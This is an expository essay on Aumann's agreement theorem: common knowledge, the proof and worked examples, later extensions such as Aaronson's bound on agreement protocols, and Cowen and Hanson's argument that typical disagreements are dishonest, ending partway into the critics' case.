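# Aumann's agreement theorem and disagreement about values

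## The theorem, its proof and its terms

Aumann's agreement theorem, which the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), concerns two people who start from the same probabilities, learn different things, and revise their probabilities correctly. If their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. Most of the theorem's difficulty lies in this idea. Economists have used the theorem to study speculative trade, and philosophers have used it to study disagreement between people who respect each other's judgment.

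The theorem partly answers the question of what two people would have to agree on if they reasoned perfectly and talked honestly. For matters of fact, such as whether a coin will land heads or whether a drug works, Aumann's result and later results that build on it give exact conditions under which they must agree. The answer is much less clear for values, meaning what people want or hold to be good. Some writers think that results of this kind constrain only beliefs, not aims. Others think that fully rational people would come to share aims too.

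Aumann's paper is four pages long, and he wrote that he was publishing the observation "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the right framework is in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across the paper as students in the summer of 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe its conclusion. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an anniversary workshop in Paris where he met Aumann, by then 96.

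### States, priors and posteriors

The model begins with a *state space*, the set of all possible states of the world relevant to the question. An *event* is a subset of the state space, and it occurs when the actual state belongs to that subset. For example, the event "the next toss lands heads" is the set of all states in which the next toss lands heads.

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities she assigns to the states before receiving any private information. If two agents have a *common prior*, any later difference in their beliefs must come from a difference in what they have learned. Aumann credits the case for this assumption to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. The assumption is contested, and Aumann himself thought everyday disagreement might count as evidence against it.

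What an agent learns enters the model through her *information partition*. A partition cuts the state space into cells that do not overlap and that together cover all of it. Whichever state is actual, the agent learns which of her cells it lies in and no more, so she cannot tell apart two states in the same cell. Her *posterior* for an event A is the share of her cell's prior probability that falls inside A. Writing p for the prior and A ∩ cell for the states that lie in both A and the cell:

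posterior for A = p(A ∩ cell) / p(cell)

Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Ann and Bob both regard every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so each gives probability 1/2 to heads on the next toss. Each then makes one private toss. Ann's partition has two cells, the states in which her toss came up heads and the states in which it came up tails, and Bob's partition divides the states by his own toss in the same way. Ann gets heads. Averaged over all possible biases, the chance of two heads in a row is 1/3 and the chance of heads on a single toss is 1/2, so her posterior for heads on the next toss is 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is 2/3. Bob gets tails, and the same method gives him a posterior of 1/3.

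At this point they disagree, and neither has made a mistake. Then they tell each other their probabilities. Ann can work out from Bob's 1/3 that he saw tails, and Bob can work out from Ann's 2/3 that she saw heads. Each now knows of one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2, although they never described their evidence to each other.

### Common knowledge

If Ann and Bob both know a fact, it is *mutual knowledge* between them, even if Ann doesn't know that Bob knows it. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

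The difference affects what people can work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a picnic at which two guests have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each guest can see every face except her own, so both messy guests already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on her face, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped it off. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both messy guests reach for a napkin at the second. Each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other messy guest would have seen only clean faces, realised that the cook meant her, and wiped her face at the first ring.

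The cook told the two of them something they both already knew. But before he spoke, neither knew that the other knew it, because neither could rule out that her own face was clean. His announcement made the fact common knowledge, and the rest followed by deduction.

Aumann's definition replaces an endless list of "she knows that he knows", which is awkward to check, with something finite. In his model, Ann knows an event E when her cell lies inside E, since E then occurs at every state she considers possible. Ann knows that Bob knows E when every one of Bob's cells that overlaps her cell lies inside E. For Ann to know that Bob knows that Ann knows E, every cell of hers that overlaps any of those cells of Bob's must also lie inside E. Each further "knows that" adds more overlapping cells. If the state space is finite, this process eventually stops, leaving a region whose border no cell of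 either agent crosses.

That region is the *common-knowledge cell*, the cell containing the actual state in the "meet" of the two partitions. An event is common knowledge exactly when it includes the whole cell. Another way to find the cell is to start from the actual state, move to any state that at least one agent cannot tell apart from it, and repeat this from each new state. The cell consists of all the states that can be reached this way.

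The idea of common knowledge is older than Aumann's paper. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*, where he used it to explain how people coordinate. Drivers, for example, keep to one side of the road because each expects the others to, and expects them to expect it. The sociologist Morris Friedell had worked out a mathematical treatment slightly earlier. Lewis's analysis was about reasons to believe, and he later regretted the name, since nothing in his account guarantees that what people commonly "know" is true. Aumann's definition does guarantee this, because the actual state always lies inside the agent's own cell. Aumann's paper does not cite Lewis, and Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, point out that the concept entered mainstream game theory only when other theorists later formulated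 it independently.

### Probability and utility

Everything so far concerns what agents believe, but what they do also depends on what they value. The Bayesian model of a rational agent has two separate parts, a probability function (the prior together with the rule for updating it) and a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

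Because probabilities and utilities are separate, two agents can agree on one and differ on the other. Suppose Ann and Bob both put the chance of rain at 30 per cent, and getting wet would lower either one's utility by 10 units. Carrying an umbrella lowers Ann's utility by 2 units and Bob's by 5, because he hates carrying things. Going without one means an expected loss of 3 units for each of them. So Ann takes an umbrella and Bob doesn't, although they agree on the chance of rain.

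A *factual disagreement* is a difference in the probabilities that two agents assign to the same event. A *value disagreement* is a difference in their utility functions that would remain if they shared every belief. Ann and Bob have a value disagreement about umbrellas. If they had instead minded carrying an umbrella equally but trusted different forecasts, a factual disagreement alone might have led them to the same two choices.

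### The theorem and its proof

In Aumann's theorem, two agents, Ann and Bob, have a common prior that gives every cell of their partitions a positive probability. If it is common knowledge at the actual state that Ann's posterior for an event A is a and Bob's is b, then a = b.

The theorem rules out common knowledge of two people's actual probabilities when those probabilities are unequal, but it can still be common knowledge that the two disagree. For example, Bob tosses a coin, looks at it and covers it, all in plain view of Ann. Ann's probability for heads is 1/2 and Bob's is either 0 or 1, so it is common knowledge that they differ. The theorem allows this because it is not common knowledge which number Bob has. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in a survey also titled *Agreeing to Disagree*, give an equivalent case with expected values in place of probabilities.

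The proof has three steps. Let C be the common-knowledge cell.

C is a union of whole cells from Ann's partition, P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ. If one of her cells contained both a state inside C and a state outside it, she could not tell the two apart, so the outside state would also belong to C, which is a contradiction. By the same reasoning, C is a union of whole cells from Bob's partition, Q₁, …, Qₘ, though the two agents may divide C differently.

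Next, consider Ann's number. It is common knowledge that her posterior is a, which means that her posterior is a at every state in C, and therefore in every one of the cells P₁ to Pₖ. For each of these cells the definition of a posterior gives

p(A ∩ Pᵢ) = a × p(Pᵢ)

The cells do not overlap and together make up C, so adding these equations together yields

p(A ∩ C) = a × p(C)

The key step is that if the probability of A equals *a* given each of several mutually exclusive pieces of information, it also equals *a* given only that one of them holds. A doctor who would put a patient's chance of recovery at 80 per cent whether a test came back positive or negative should put it at 80 per cent before seeing the result.

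The same argument applies to Bob. His posterior is b in each of the cells Q₁ to Qₘ, so summing over them gives p(A ∩ C) = b × p(C). Ann's equation has the same left-hand side, and p(C) is greater than zero, so a = b.

Common knowledge ensures that both agents' averages are taken over the same region, C, and the common prior ensures that both use the same p. If Bob had started from a different prior r, the proof would have shown only that Ann's probability is p(A | C) and Bob's is r(A | C), which can differ by any amount. With a common prior, both must equal p(A | C), the probability that an outsider with the same prior would assign if they knew only what was common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Any further private information Ann and Bob have must leave their probabilities for A at this value. The proof uses no utility function, so it holds even if Ann and Bob want opposite things.

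The model also makes assumptions that the one-sentence version of the theorem leaves out. Aumann mentioned one, that the agents' partitions are common knowledge. He thought this added nothing to the model, since a full description of a state already includes how each person gets her information. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four. The agents must have common knowledge of which prior they share, that each of them updates by the ratio given above, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that they update only on truths. Together these are stronger than having a common prior and updating on it properly. Lederman constructs cases in which agents have a common prior, update correctly, and lack only common knowledge of one such condition, yet openly assign different probabilities to the same proposition.

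### A four-state example

Aumann also showed that mutual knowledge of the posteriors is not enough for the theorem. His example has four states, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with prior probability 1/4. Ann's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and Bob's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}. The event A is {1, 4}, and the actual state is 1.

Ann learns that the state is 1 or 2. One of these two equally likely states is in A, so her posterior is 1/2. Bob learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and since only one of the three is in A, his posterior is 1/3.

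Bob's cell is {1, 2, 3} at both of the states Ann considers possible, 1 and 2, so she knows that his posterior is 1/3. Bob cannot tell whether Ann's cell is {1, 2} or {3, 4}, but each contains exactly one state of A, so he knows that her posterior is 1/2. Their posteriors therefore differ even though they share a prior and know each other's posteriors.

The example is consistent with the theorem because Bob's posterior of 1/3 is not common knowledge. As far as Bob can tell, the state might be 3. Ann's cell would then be {3, 4}, so she would have to allow that the state was 4, in which case Bob's posterior for A would be 1. So although Ann knows Bob's posterior, Bob does not know that she knows it.

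The same failure appears in the proof. State 3 is reachable from state 1 through Bob's cell, and state 4 from state 3 through Ann's, so the common-knowledge cell is the whole state space. Ann's posterior is 1/2 in both of her cells, which equals the prior probability of A. Bob's posterior is not constant, since it is 1/3 in a cell with probability 3/4 and 1 in a cell with probability 1/4. These values average to 1/2, but his posterior is not 1/2 in any state.

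Ann and Bob now take turns announcing their posteriors, starting with Ann. Under Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's rule for updating on an announcement, the hearer keeps only the states in her cell at which the speaker would have announced that number.

Ann goes first and says 1/2. She would have said 1/2 at any of the four states, so Bob rules out no states and still knows only that the state is in {1, 2, 3}. He says 1/3. He would have said that at states 1, 2 and 3, but at state 4 he would have said 1, so it is now common knowledge that the state is not 4.

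Ann already knew that the state was not 4, so her cell is still {1, 2} and she says 1/2 again. Her second 1/2 gives Bob new information. If the state had been 3, Ann would have started with the cell {3, 4}, Bob's 1/3 would have ruled out 4, and she would have said 0, because state 3 is not in A. Bob can therefore conclude that the state is not 3. His cell shrinks to {1, 2}, and his posterior rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

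So they agree, and by now both numbers are common knowledge. Bob's announcement worked much as the cook's did at the picnic. Ann could have predicted that he would say 1/3, so hearing it taught her nothing about the state. But once he had said it, Bob could be sure that she had ruled out state 4, and so he could learn something from her next reply.

The conversation would have gone differently at other states:

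| Actual state | In A? | Ann | Bob | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At states 3 and 4, the exchange lets them learn the true answer. At states 1 and 2 it cannot, because neither has information that distinguishes those two states, and 1/2 is the probability their joint evidence supports.

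Real exchanges are more complicated, mostly because people do not know how much evidence the other person's number is based on. Aumann illustrates this with the coin. Suppose Ann tosses it four times and gets three heads, while Bob tosses it four times and gets one. Their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as after a single toss each. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, Ann cannot tell whether Bob's 1/3 rests on one toss or on many, and one round of announcements may not bring them to agreement. Each has to use the common prior to estimate how many tosses the other probably made, revise, and announce again, until the numbers match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that the numbers always end up matching if there are finitely many states.

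Bonanno and Nehring work through an exchange of this longer kind. Two scientists agree that the true law of nature is one of seven, α, β, γ, δ, ε, ζ and η, with prior probabilities of 4/32, 2/32, 8/32, 5/32, 7/32, 2/32 and 4/32 respectively. They want to know whether a certain proposition is true. It holds under α, γ, δ and ε, so both scientists start by giving it a probability of 24/32, or 75 per cent. The true law is ζ, so the proposition is false. One scientist's experiment rules out all but δ, ε and ζ, which gives her a posterior of 12/14. The other's rules out all but γ, ε, ζ and η, which gives a posterior of 15/21.

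They email each other these numbers. If the law were η, the first scientist's experiment would have identified it and she would have reported 0, so the second scientist strikes out η. If it were δ, the second scientist would have reported 9/11, so the first strikes out δ. Their new posteriors are 7/9 and 15/17, which they also send. The first scientist learns nothing more. The second reasons that if the law were γ, her colleague would now be certain of the proposition, so she strikes out γ. That leaves both of them with ε and ζ and a posterior of 7/9, about 78 per cent. They updated correctly at every step and reported honestly, but the number they agree on is slightly further from the truth than the one they started with.

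## The case that honest people should not disagree about facts

On its own, Aumann's theorem has little bearing on ordinary arguments, because real people do not have common knowledge of each other's exact probabilities or a prior over every possible state of the world. Those who think the theorem matters anyway rely on later results showing that agreement still follows without most of its assumptions. Agreement no longer follows if people have different priors, so much of the case consists of arguing that different priors do not excuse ordinary disagreement.

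*Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), by the economists Cowen and Hanson, begins with a parable. John and Mary hear a noise, look out of neighbouring windows and see the same car speeding away. John's first impression is of an old tan Ford and Mary's is of a newer brown Chevy, and they tell each other so. If Mary thinks that John is honest, and that he would believe what she believes if he had her information, then his impression is evidence about the car. Both can misperceive things, and Mary has no reason to trust her impression more just because it is hers.

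Mary might have a better reason, such as having perfect eyesight when John is short-sighted. But then John should also give her impression more weight, and if they agree on the weights they can agree about the car. If they are unsure whose eyesight is better, that is another question of fact, and they can pool what they know about it, such as which of them wears glasses. The argument covers any dispute in which people agree what the answer would be in each possible world and differ only over which world is real. Cowen and Hanson include disputes over whether quantum mechanics is correct and which candidate would bring prosperity.

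Agreement in this sense can leave both people more confident than either was alone, rather than at the average of their views. The forum post *Aumann-agreement is common* gives an example. Suppose John and Mary both start at even odds that a car is a Ford, and each then gets an independent glimpse that favours a Ford by four to one. Each is now at 80 per cent. When they exchange numbers, the odds multiply to sixteen to one, so both should move to 94 per cent.

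### Weaker assumptions

John and Mary must agree even if they don't know each other's exact estimates, as long as it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is at least as old as Mary thinks it is. Over the common-knowledge cell, John's estimates average out to the expected age of the car given that cell, and so do Mary's, by the same averaging that proves Aumann's theorem. Since John's estimate is never below Mary's and the two averages are equal, their estimates must be equal at every state in the cell. Cowen and Hanson list similar results for groups, whose members must agree if they have common knowledge of who has the highest estimate, or of a single statistic that rises whenever anyone's estimate rises.

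Bets are an example. When two people who care only about their expected winnings agree to a bet, it is common knowledge that each expects to gain. But one person's gain is the other's loss, so people with a common prior could not agree to such a bet. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended the idea to markets in 1982. As Bonanno and Nehring summarise their result, traders who have already divided their goods efficiently cannot have common knowledge that they all want to trade again just because new information has come in. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) gives the example of a share on offer at $50, where the offer itself suggests that the seller knows something that makes the share worth less.

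People are also seldom certain what others think, because they may have misheard or been lied to. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet dealt with this in 1989 by replacing knowledge with strong belief. For a number p between 0 and 1, an agent *p-believes* an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. Here p is a level of confidence, not the prior. An event E is *common p-belief* if some event Z has occurred such that, whenever Z occurs, everyone p-believes Z and p-believes E.

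Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, state the economist Zvika Neeman's later form of the result. If agents share a prior, and their posteriors for an event A are common p-belief, then no two of those posteriors differ by more than 1 − p.

The proof adapts Aumann's. Let C be the set of states at which the posteriors are common p-belief, and let x be the prior probability of A given C. Take all of Ann's cells in which she p-believes that the state is in C. Together these cells contain all of C, and C makes up at least a share p of their probability. Ann's posterior for A is the same number, a, in each cell, so it is also a for the region as a whole. So a is a weighted average of x, with weight at least p, and the probability of A in the rest of the region, with weight at most 1 − p. The latter probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so a lies between px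 and px + (1 − p). Bob's posterior lies in the same interval, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

With p at 0.95, the posteriors can be at most 5 percentage points apart, and with p at 1 they are equal, as in Aumann's theorem. Cowen and Hanson explain why small doubts allow only small disagreements. Mary's estimate is an average of what she would think if John were honest and had heard her correctly, and what she would think if not. If the second case is unlikely, it gets little weight.

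Pacuit and Yang extend this to agents whose degrees of belief need not be probabilities. In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) split the shortfall from common knowledge into two parts, δ and ε. Suppose that for some event B, each person has an event she can always recognise that differs from B by at most a share δ of B's probability, and that at most a share ε of B falls outside the states where the posteriors have the values in question. Then the posteriors differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), provided that 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. If δ and ε are both 0.01, the gap is at most about 3 percentage points. Earlier bounds of this kind applied only to countable sets of states, but this one also covers continuous quantities. The paper also treats conversations over a noisy channel.

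Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, derive an agreement theorem without assuming a common prior or information partitions. They replace the single prior with a family of probability measures, each relative to a particular piece of information and all linked by a chain rule. The theorem does not show that people with arbitrary priors must agree. Any valid agreement theorem has to link people's probabilities somehow, because two people with different priors and no private information can openly disagree for ever.

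Cowen and Hanson also argue that people can be quite irrational and still fall under the theorem, as long as they have a "rational core". They compare such a person to a company with many irrational employees and a sensible chief executive who controls its official statements. The chief executive treats the employees' reports as data and tries to correct for their biases. Some of the corrections will be wrong, but two companies with executives like this would not knowingly issue conflicting statements. The theorems don't show how many people have such a core, which is a question about psychology.

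One real exception comes from physics. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa, 2026) considers two observers who measure parts of a quantum system and become commonly certain of each other's probabilities for some property. If the measurements commute with each other and with that property, meaning that their order makes no difference, the probabilities must be equal. If one observer's measurement does not commute with the property, the probabilities can differ, though storing the measurement outcomes in an ordinary classical record restores agreement. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) presents an agreement theorem that does not assume a true state that stays the same when people gather information about it. Neither result justifies John and Mary's disagreement about the age of a car, since looking at a car does not change its age.

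### Conversations that end in agreement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people could reach the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem requires by announcing their probabilities in turn. If Bob would learn something from Ann's announcement at any state, the announcement splits at least one cell of his partition. Bayesian agents never forget, so the pieces never rejoin. A partition of n states can split at most n − 1 times, so eventually nobody learns anything from the announcements. From then on, each person can predict the other's next announcement at every state. The probabilities are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

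A finite conversation could still be absurdly long. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), Aaronson writes that he first conjectured this was how honest, rational people could fail to agree, but he went on to prove that approximate agreement takes relatively few messages. If Ann and Bob are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a future event, their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. Agreeing to within 0.25 with a probability of 75 per cent takes at most 64 messages, and agreeing to within 0.1 with a probability of 90 per cent takes at most 1,000.

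The proof tracks the square of each person's estimate, averaged over the common prior. This average lies between 0 and 1 because the estimates do. When Ann announces her estimate, Bob learns what the announcement conveys and still has his private information, so the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two. If they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². Bob's reply then does the same for Ann. Each message that leaves them in disagreement therefore raises the average by more than δε², so fewer than 1/(δε²) such messages are possible.

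The messages can also be very crude. Suppose a third person shares the prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private information. Ann and Bob can both work out this listener's estimate, so each need only say whether their own is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with it. This increases the number of messages by a constant factor. Aaronson also extends the bound to larger groups in which people talk only to their neighbours.

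His result has two limits. The probability of agreement is calculated from the shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong about the world, the guarantee may mean little in practice. The agreement may also be temporary, because later messages can bring back the disagreement.

Computing the messages is harder than sending them, since a perfect Bayesian has to reason about every possible state. Aaronson therefore considers agents who can only work out the quantity for any given state and draw random samples from the states that either of them might consider possible. Before they talk, Ann samples states she considers possible. For each of these, she samples states Bob would consider possible, and so on. She uses the resulting tree to estimate what each message implies. Sampling alone would fail when her estimate fell very near the border between two messages, so Aaronson has the agents add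 a little random noise to what they announce. A referee with unlimited computing power, who knew the true state and had read the entire conversation, could barely distinguish these agents from perfect Bayesians.

The work this takes does not increase with the amount the agents know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even when δ and ε are both 1/2, Aaronson's bound is more than 2^36864 calls to the agents' two basic procedures, though he expects better methods to lower it. As it stands, the result shows that knowing a lot is no barrier in principle to agreement, but it does not describe anything a person could do.

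Conversations between perfect Bayesians would also look strange. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Ann, having heard this, puts it at 90. Most people would expect Bob to move only to 10 or 15 per cent. But consider a bystander who shares their prior and has heard only the two announcements. Ann had already taken Bob's 5 per cent into account, so the bystander's own estimate is now 90. Bob's next estimate will be this figure adjusted for what he privately knows, and such adjustments average out to zero. The bystander should therefore expect Bob's next answer to be 90 per cent on average, though it might be 85 or 95.

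Aaronson describes this as what Ann herself should expect, which is too strong. In the four-state example, Ann announces 1/2 while knowing that Bob will answer 1/3. The public version does hold. From what the two have said aloud alone, nobody should be able to predict whether Bob's next number will be above or below Ann's last one. Cowen and Hanson take this version from a paper Hanson published in 2002, and it is enough for Aaronson's bound on the number of messages.

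In ordinary arguments this prediction is easy. If John says the car is six years old and Mary says three, Mary can be fairly sure that John's next estimate will be more than three. Aaronson thinks mathematicians sometimes come closer to the ideal. He describes seeing two people argue furiously at a blackboard, then finding them still arguing five minutes later, but with their sides swapped.

### Shared evidence and different priors

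Other results do not assume a common prior but require shared evidence instead. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage considered people who assign different probabilities to a finite list of hypotheses and then see the same long run of independent observations. If they all give the true hypothesis some positive probability, and the hypotheses predict different patterns of observations, they will almost certainly all become nearly sure of the true one. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem in 1962. As Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) summarise it in *Change My View?*, if two Bayesians with non-dogmatic priors observe the same complete and infinite sequence of evidence, their probabilities for future events converge.

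"Non-dogmatic" here means absolute continuity. Both people can be sure of converging only if neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. Suppose Ann regards every bias of a coin as equally likely, while Bob starts as though he had already seen seven heads and one tail. Her probability for heads on the next toss is 50 per cent and his is 80. They then see heads on exactly half the tosses. After ten tosses Ann is at 50 per cent and Bob at 65, and after a thousand Bob is at 50.3. But if Bob had been certain from the start that the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, no run of tosses would have changed his estimate.

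This gives some support to the view that honest people should agree, because it means that a difference in priors need not last. But the theorem gives no date by which people must converge, and it concerns what they expect to observe, which may not include what they are arguing about. Suppose Ann and Bob both think a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. A witness who knows the truth says that he is guilty. Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the witness always tells the truth and a 20 per cent chance that he always lies, and Bob thinks the reverse. After the testimony, Ann's probability of guilt is 80 per cent and Bob's is 20 per cent. If they never get any other evidence, they will agree perfectly about what the witness will say next but never about whether the defendant is guilty. Freeborn and colleagues draw on Freeborn's earlier models of linked beliefs, in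 which rational people with different background beliefs can move apart in this way after seeing identical evidence.

### Agreement and accuracy

People who agree may still be wrong. In Bonanno and Nehring's example, two scientists came to agree that a false proposition was 78 per cent likely to be true, because their experiments had by chance given misleading results.

Two people can also agree without using all the evidence they have between them. Suppose Ann and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the question is whether the results match. Whatever Ann sees, her probability of a match is 1/2, and the same is true of Bob. They agree from the start, so they learn nothing by announcing their probabilities. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer.

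Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, identify a condition that excludes cases like the coins. They call two people's pieces of information *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two glimpses of the same car are often substitutes. The coins are the opposite, because each is useless without the other. The paper proves that when the information consists of substitutes, people who are close to agreement are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything they know. The paper treats that estimate as the truth, so the theorem doesn't protect against misleading evidence. The result matters for the practical side of the argument because it identifies when exchanging opinions alone is nearly as good as exchanging reasons.

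### How people behave when they disagree

Cowen and Hanson treat persistent disagreement as a familiar fact, and they cite a laboratory experiment by Hanson and William Nelson in which it occurred. *Diverging Opinions* (2012) describes another experiment that helps to explain why disagreement persists. Its subjects went on disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree. They discounted information that reached them through other people's actions, but not information they received directly. The paper's interpretation is that people are too sceptical of how well others make decisions. Such scepticism would undermine the process the theorems describe, in which people use another person's opinion as a substitute for evidence they have not seen.

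Outside the laboratory, the same evidence sometimes drives people apart. Freeborn and colleagues cite American polls about the Senate hearing of September 2018, at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified. Beforehand, 32 per cent of respondents believed Ford, 26 per cent believed Kavanaugh and 42 per cent were unsure. Days later, 45 per cent believed Ford, 33 per cent believed Kavanaugh and 22 per cent were unsure. The split followed party lines, with 73 per cent of Democrats believing Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believing Kavanaugh. This looks like the case of the unreliable witness, with each party starting from a different view of who could be trusted. It does not test Aumann's theorem, since the viewers were not exchanging probabilities with one another.

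Freeborn and colleagues studied which argumentative strategies are associated with changing someone's mind. They analyzed 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a badge called a delta to any reply that changes their view. The researchers used language models to classify the replies by strategy, then ran a regression to estimate how each of ten strategies related to winning a delta.

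| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

A positive number means that replies using the strategy did better. Replies that made concessions did best, and replies that appealed to logic and evidence did slightly worse than those that didn't. The other four strategies had no significant effect. It would be odd for a speaker's manner to sway a Bayesian more than the evidence does, except that manner may itself be evidence of whether the speaker is honest. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that concessions work partly by making the listener more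 willing to trust what follows.

The study is weak support for any firm conclusion. People did little to check the language models' labels, and the logic category may include replies that only mention evidence. The forum's users have volunteered to have their minds changed. A badge records that someone admitted to changing their view, but it does not show whether two people's probabilities have converged. Friendly replies may also be more common under posts whose writers were already wavering.

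*Aumann-agreement is common* offers a reason to doubt that people disagree as much as it seems. Its writer describes a holiday in Norway on which he and his wife took other people's word for ferry times, museum exhibits and a flooded railway line. In each case one side knew something that the other did not, and the difference vanished as soon as they communicated. Nobody remembers these episodes as disagreements. People remember the disagreements that lasted, often because the two sides did not trust each other, and these are a poor sample of how people handle differences of opinion. This is a fair point about how often people disagree, but it does not address the persistent disputes between people who say they respect each other, which are the ones that interest Cowen and Hanson.

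### Whether typical disagreements are honest

Honest people could still rationally disagree about facts if they started from different priors. Aaronson finds this hard to accept. He argues that whatever made two people's priors differ, whether friends or kindergarten teachers, there was a time before that influence when their priors were the same, and everything since then counts as information. Traced back far enough, the difference has to lie in their genes. He then asks how confident anyone should be in an opinion if she knows that with different genes she would hold the opposite one. Hanson has a formal version of this argument, which relies on people's beliefs about where their priors came from.

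Cowen and Hanson ask whether disagreements are honest, without trying to settle which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because the people involved systematically violate the standards of rationality that they profess and apply to others. By this definition, someone can be dishonest while sincerely believing what she says.

Cowen and Hanson first look for a difference in priors that could explain why people disagree about so many things. Genes cannot encode an opinion on every topic people argue about, because there are far more topics than DNA has room for, but they could encode a general belief that one reasons better than other people. Chance influences, such as a person's mood or the way she first heard a question framed, then push her towards an opinion, and her belief in her own judgment keeps her there. Cowen and Hanson call such a prior *self-favouring*.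 They cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

Cowen and Hanson find that people do not accept self-favouring priors in others. Observers complain about a school administrator who favours his own son for an award, or a manager who trusts his own judgment on an engineering question over that of better-qualified staff, usually because they think the person believes something flattering without enough reason. Cowen and Hanson connect this complaint to a principle they call *indexical independence*. Mary's chance of being right may depend on her intelligence, experience and education, but once these are known, it cannot also depend on whether Mary is *me*. If John has a self-favouring prior,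 he breaks this rule, because he believes that John reasons better than Mary but would have believed the reverse if he had been born as Mary.

Cowen and Hanson conclude, tentatively, that typical disagreements are dishonest, because people use priors that they condemn in everyone else. They think self-deception hides this from the people who do it. For example, someone asked why he thinks so well of himself will point to a project that went well.

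That answer is also the weakest part of the argument. If John's record is better than Mary's, his confidence rests on evidence and breaks no rule, and an observer may find it hard to tell whether such confidence is justified. Cowen and Hanson can reply that John and Mary cannot both be the better reasoner, and that if they share a prior and know each other's views, they ought to be able to agree on which of them is, but this reply assumes the common prior again.

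Cowen and Hanson also try to estimate how many people meet their standard. They call an honest truth-seeker *meta-rational* if she has no self-favouring prior and acts as if she understood the theory of disagreement. Two such people who recognised each other would stop disagreeing, except over matters such as values. Suppose one person in ten thousand is meta-rational, and two billion people each have a hundred conversations long enough for two meta-rational people to recognise each other. There should then be about a thousand pairs who have stopped disagreeing in this way. Two million academics with a thousand such conversations each should include ten pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, leaving aside cults and devoted fans, so they infer that either almost nobody is meta-rational or such people cannot recognise one another. They admit that the observation is hard to verify, and pairs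 who quietly agree are unlikely to attract attention.

Cowen and Hanson suggest that readers who hope to be exceptions look for signs of self-deception, such as emotional arousal, self-interest or an unwillingness to consider opposing arguments, and disagree only with people who show these signs more strongly than they do themselves. They add that a self-deceived person could easily pick whichever signs count against her opponent. Anyone who thinks self-favouring priors are rational can reject their conclusion, but then has to stop criticising others for beliefs based on such priors.

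## The case that rational people can disagree about facts

Cowen and Hanson's argument works only if people have a common prior, or have no good reason to keep different priors. Their critics challenge the common prior, Aumann's assumptions about what people know about one another, and the hope that shared evidence will eventually lead people to agree.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, used the theorem to argue against its assumption of a common prior. If people had a common prior, they could not publicly disagree about anything, even if they began with different information. But apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time. Morris concluded that a theory that assumes common priors will miss important features of the world.

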